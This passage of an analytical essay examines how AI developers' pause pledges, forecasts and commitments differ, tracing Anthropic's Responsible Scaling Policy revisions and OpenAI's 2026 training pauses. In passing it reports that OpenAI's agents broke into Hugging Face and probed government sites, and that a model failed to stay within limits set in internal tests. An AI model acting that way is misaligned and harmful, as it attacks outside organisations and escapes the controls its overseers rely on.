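A reader can use the last column to check a timeline against a pledge. Suppose the firm has promised to pause if its safeguards aren't ready, and wouldn't pause for any other reason. Its safety team thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the safeguards will be late. If the firm publishes a forecast of 78 per cent, it sees only a 4 per cent chance of pausing, so it expects to keep its promise in 4/25, or 16 per cent, of the cases where the promise applies. Either the safety team overestimates the chance of a delay, or whoever wrote the forecast doesn't believe the firm will keep its promise.

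The method works well only if a pause would make a large difference, because no one can forecast AI to the nearest percentage point. If the two conditional figures were 62 and 58 per cent, a forecast of 60 would imply an even chance of a pause, and 61 would imply one chance in four.

The firm must also say what it means by a pause. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Such a pause might delay the capability very little, so 30 per cent would be the wrong figure for it.

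If the firm accepted the strong thesis, it could publish the 80 and the 30 but not the 60. That restriction has some merit even if the thesis is false, because the 60 per cent figure combines the difficulty of the research, which the firm can't choose, with the firm's own decision about pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, objects to thinking of AI development as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He means that the size of the risk depends on what developers do.

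### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer can avoid forecasting its own choice by saying only what it will do if something happens. Anthropic (2023) did this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outstripped its ability to comply with the safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of its own policy.

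Anthropic kept its pledge to pause separate from its forecasts. Before each training run it would predict what the new model could do, and it said that these predictions were "not hard commitments". Despite the pledge, Anthropic could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. It could also amend the policy if its board approved and it recorded the change before acting on it.

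In March 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and will grade its own progress on them.

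Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic's post announcing the change (2026) adds that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments have been slow to act, and that one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

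In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments". He says the company will instead make arguments it finds reasonable and decide whether the benefits exceed the risks. He still thinks breaking a commitment openly now is more honest than breaking it silently later.

He is right that the change was made openly, so Anthropic kept its promise to announce it. It is harder to say whether Anthropic wronged anyone by withdrawing its other promise, the pledge to pause. That pledge was a promise by any ordinary standard, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, also describes it as a commitment to pause. Like a central bank's promise of low rates, it had some of its benefits before it had to be acted on. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar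 frameworks within months. Keeping the pledge would have become burdensome only later, when safeguards were harder to build and rivals were close. But Anthropic had already taken on some burden under the policy by introducing the third level of safeguards in May 2025.

Like the runner who promised her friend, Anthropic needed a reason that the people relying on it ought to accept. Its reason looks weaker beside its own 2023 policy, which left other companies' AI models out of the baseline for measuring risk. Anthropic wrote there that the danger of others' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous as well. Anthropic could reply that this passage was about measuring risk, and that the new argument is about whether a pause would reduce it. The difference is real, and people who relied on the pledge had some warning, because Anthropic had reserved the right to revise key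 commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones.

Anthropic has kept part of the pledge. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), version 3.1 clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. A pause is therefore still one of its options, in Levi's sense, but this doesn't show how likely one is. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the main change.

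A hurried reader could still easily mistake a forecast in the present policy for a promise. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says that it "will maintain or improve" its existing protections, which is a commitment. It then says that it "expects" to keep meeting its stricter recommendations for the industry but can't guarantee it, which is a forecast. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals from its roadmap, launching some ambitious security research and finishing an internal report on data retention. It had chosen goals that were largely within its control, much as D'Cruz advises people to do when they promise.

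### Plans to release and plans to resume

OpenAI never made such a detailed pledge about pausing, but it has paused more often. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and being scored, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September OpenAI described the pause as acting on its commitment to respond to unacceptable risks by means that include "slowing or stopping" its work.

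OpenAI paused training again before the month was over. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to release to the public in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

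OpenAI doesn't deserve blame for missing the October release, though a record of its forecasts might count it as a miss. The company intended to release the model then and changed its mind for a good reason. Customers who had planned to use the model in October may be disappointed, but they have a claim only if OpenAI had promised it to them. If investors and journalists scored companies on whether they released models on time, companies would have a motive to release models that had failed their safety tests.

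The condition for resuming is a commitment, since OpenAI would do wrong if it started again without the safeguards. But the commitment is weak because OpenAI itself decides when the condition is met, like the British minister who will legislate "wherever necessary", and no outsider can measure its confidence. The condition also includes no forecast of when training will resume. Readers who remembered the two-week pause in the summer might have expected another short one, but that would have been their own forecast.

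### Promises that depend on other firms

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. "We" could mean Anthropic or the whole industry, depending on which of his three steps is meant. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic will take the first step on its own, by giving independent evaluators the same access to its systems as employees have. Amodei can promise that step, but he can only propose and try to bring about the other two, which are an agreement among AI companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits, and an understanding with authoritarian governments.

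Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same" about evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither statement fully endorses the plan. Altman committed OpenAI to one of three steps, and Musk committed xAI to nothing. The wording of headlines again made a difference, because *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) could lead a reader to think the evaluators were already at work, when Anthropic had said only that it would let them in.

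On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Donald Trump at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". He may be right, because a promise can give other people a claim even if no court will enforce it. A signatory that ignored the accord would wrong the others that had paid to comply, but they could do little except complain. By November Amodei was proposing principles for legislation, alongside a list of steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

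The table applies the four tests to the developers' statements.

| Statement | What would show it mistaken | Who may complain | What would change it | Speaker's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an automated researcher by March 2028 | Missing the date while still trying, if it misjudged the difficulty | Hardly anyone, unless OpenAI gave them an assurance | New evidence or a new decision | Over the effort, but not over the results |
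| Anthropic, 2023: a pause if safeguards fall behind | Nothing; carrying on would have been a failure to act | Staff, customers and governments that relied on it | A new decision, announced first | Nearly full |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra in October | Nothing; shelving it was a new decision | Customers to whom OpenAI had promised it | A new decision | Full |
| OpenAI: no training until it is confident of its safeguards | Nothing; resuming too soon would be a failure to act | The public, but only OpenAI knows how confident it is | A new decision | Full |
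| Anthropic and OpenAI: evaluators with employees' access | Nothing; keeping them out would be a failure to act | Anyone who relied on it, including the other company | A new decision, which the company would have to justify | Nearly full, once evaluators agree to come |
| Six companies: the White House accord | Nothing; ignoring it would be a failure to act | The government and the other signatories, though not in court | A new decision, which the company would have to justify | High |

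A promise that depends on other firms can be kept without anyone acting, a weakness these tests don't reveal. If two developers each say, "We'll slow down if you do," both keep their word even if neither slows down. Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments are like this. For example, it will match its competitors' safety measures if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models has good ones. If every developer adopted only that clause, none would have to act. With the evaluators, Anthropic avoided this problem by going first, and OpenAI followed.

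### "Others will build it anyway"

An AI firm that slows down first takes a risk, because the others may not follow. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 10 to each of two firms, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Each firm should slow down only if it thinks the probability that the other will is above 0.6. If the head of one firm keeps saying in public that nobody else will slow down, the other firm has less reason to expect his firm to do so. It then has less reason to slow down itself, so his forecast helps to make itself true.

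AI developers often make forecasts that cover their own conduct. Outlook India reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public. He runs one of the companies doing the research, so he was partly forecasting his own conduct. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, sets out to map the risks of powerful AI and make a plan for surviving them. In a reply titled *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi objects that Amodei affirms his commitment to racing by "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless".

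Professor Procrastinate's forecast was a poor excuse because writing the review was up to him. A developer that predicts what its rivals will do is more like the professor's editor. It can't make their decisions for them, and it would be foolish to ignore what they are likely to do. Developers give this reply when accused of making excuses, and it has some force, since several companies have the money and skill to build such systems and a pause by one wouldn't stop the rest.

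But the word "anyway" implies that the rivals are just as likely to go ahead if this firm pauses, which is a stronger claim than that they will probably go ahead. Suppose the chance that somebody builds a dangerous kind of system by 2028 is 90 per cent if a careful firm carries on and 75 per cent if it pauses. Suppose also that such a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the careful firm is still at the frontier, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. The chance of a disaster is then 9 per cent (0.9 × 0.1) if the firm carries on and 15 per cent (0.75 × 0.2) if it pauses, so it should carry on. But if its pause made others hesitate enough to bring the 75 per cent below 45, pausing would be safer. The argument therefore depends on how much the firm influences its rivals, and a firm that wants to carry on has a motive to underestimate this.

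Anthropic hopes to start what it calls a race to the top, in which its good practices spread to its competitors, and it says that its scaling policy did spread. In December, thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. If a firm has enough influence to make its rivals safer, it probably has some influence on their speed as well. Anthropic could answer that a safety policy is much easier to copy than a pause. That seems true, but Anthropic would still have some influence on its rivals' speed.

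It also matters that Anthropic gave up its pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do later. When it described careful developers pausing while reckless ones carried on, it added that "this situation has not yet arisen". Under the new policy, if the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic wants to justify a decision partly by the risks that other developers create, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and say what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies, must both approve. These rules make the argument harder to use casually, but five developers could all follow them, each correctly predict that the other four will carry on, and together bring about what they all say they fear.

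### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for a mixed statement is to publish only conditional forecasts. AI Futures, a forecasting group, states its forecasts on the condition that progress is as fast as is technically feasible. A developer could likewise give the 80 and 30 per cent from the invented example and leave out the 60. Readers who think a pause unlikely could then apply their own probability of one. But many readers want to know what will happen, and the developer would no longer be telling them. Conditional forecasts are also difficult to score. Every pause in 2026 moved the industry further from the fastest feasible pace, so if a capability arrives later than AI Futures expects, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or its condition failed. Another drawback for a developer is that it would have to admit how much difference a pause would make.

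Outsiders could supply the missing figure. Someone with no stake in the company has less reason to flatter it and can predict its decision about pausing like any other event. But outsiders usually know less. Even the observers in Buehler and colleagues' tutorial experiment, who had read the students' plans or past records, did no better than the students. Forecasters with access to a company's plans might do better, but the company would have to trust them with its secrets, and they might not be able to publish their reasons. Their forecast could also affect the decision, because if they announced that a firm was 90 per cent likely to break its pledge, its rivals would have less reason to keep theirs.

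It would be easier to label each part of a statement. A developer might write: "We plan to build an automated researcher by March 2028. If we don't pause, we think we have a 50 per cent chance of doing so by then. We promise not to use it until our safeguards have passed an outside test." The first sentence is a plan, the second a conditional forecast and the third a commitment. Anyone who read all three would be unlikely to confuse them, but headline writers would probably keep only the date. Labels also make it easier to weaken a promise. When Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, it made the policy clearer but, in the same document, stopped promising to pause. Perhaps it had promised too much before, but readers have reason to check whether a newly labelled "goal" used to be a commitment.

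At present, AI developers mostly judge for themselves, sometimes quite strictly, whether they have met a target or kept a promise, although an outside judge could do this. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of tests three days late, and it then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. It said that this would prevent rushed work. That may be so, but loosening a limit after missing it can also raise suspicion. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic will pay for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its main procedures. If it removes important information from the public version of a risk report on its most capable models, it must also let at least one outside expert read a nearly complete version and comment publicly. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

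Outside judges cost money and need access to confidential work, and good ones are scarce. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations for this kind of review. Judges also need a clear standard, which is hard to write in advance. Anthropic found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and by the time a long laboratory study of biological risk was complete, more powerful models were available. A standard can go out of date too, but changing it late lets the developer choose one that it will pass. If OpenAI wants anyone else to confirm that it has an automated researcher in March 2028, it should settle the definition and name the judge before it knows how the test will turn out.
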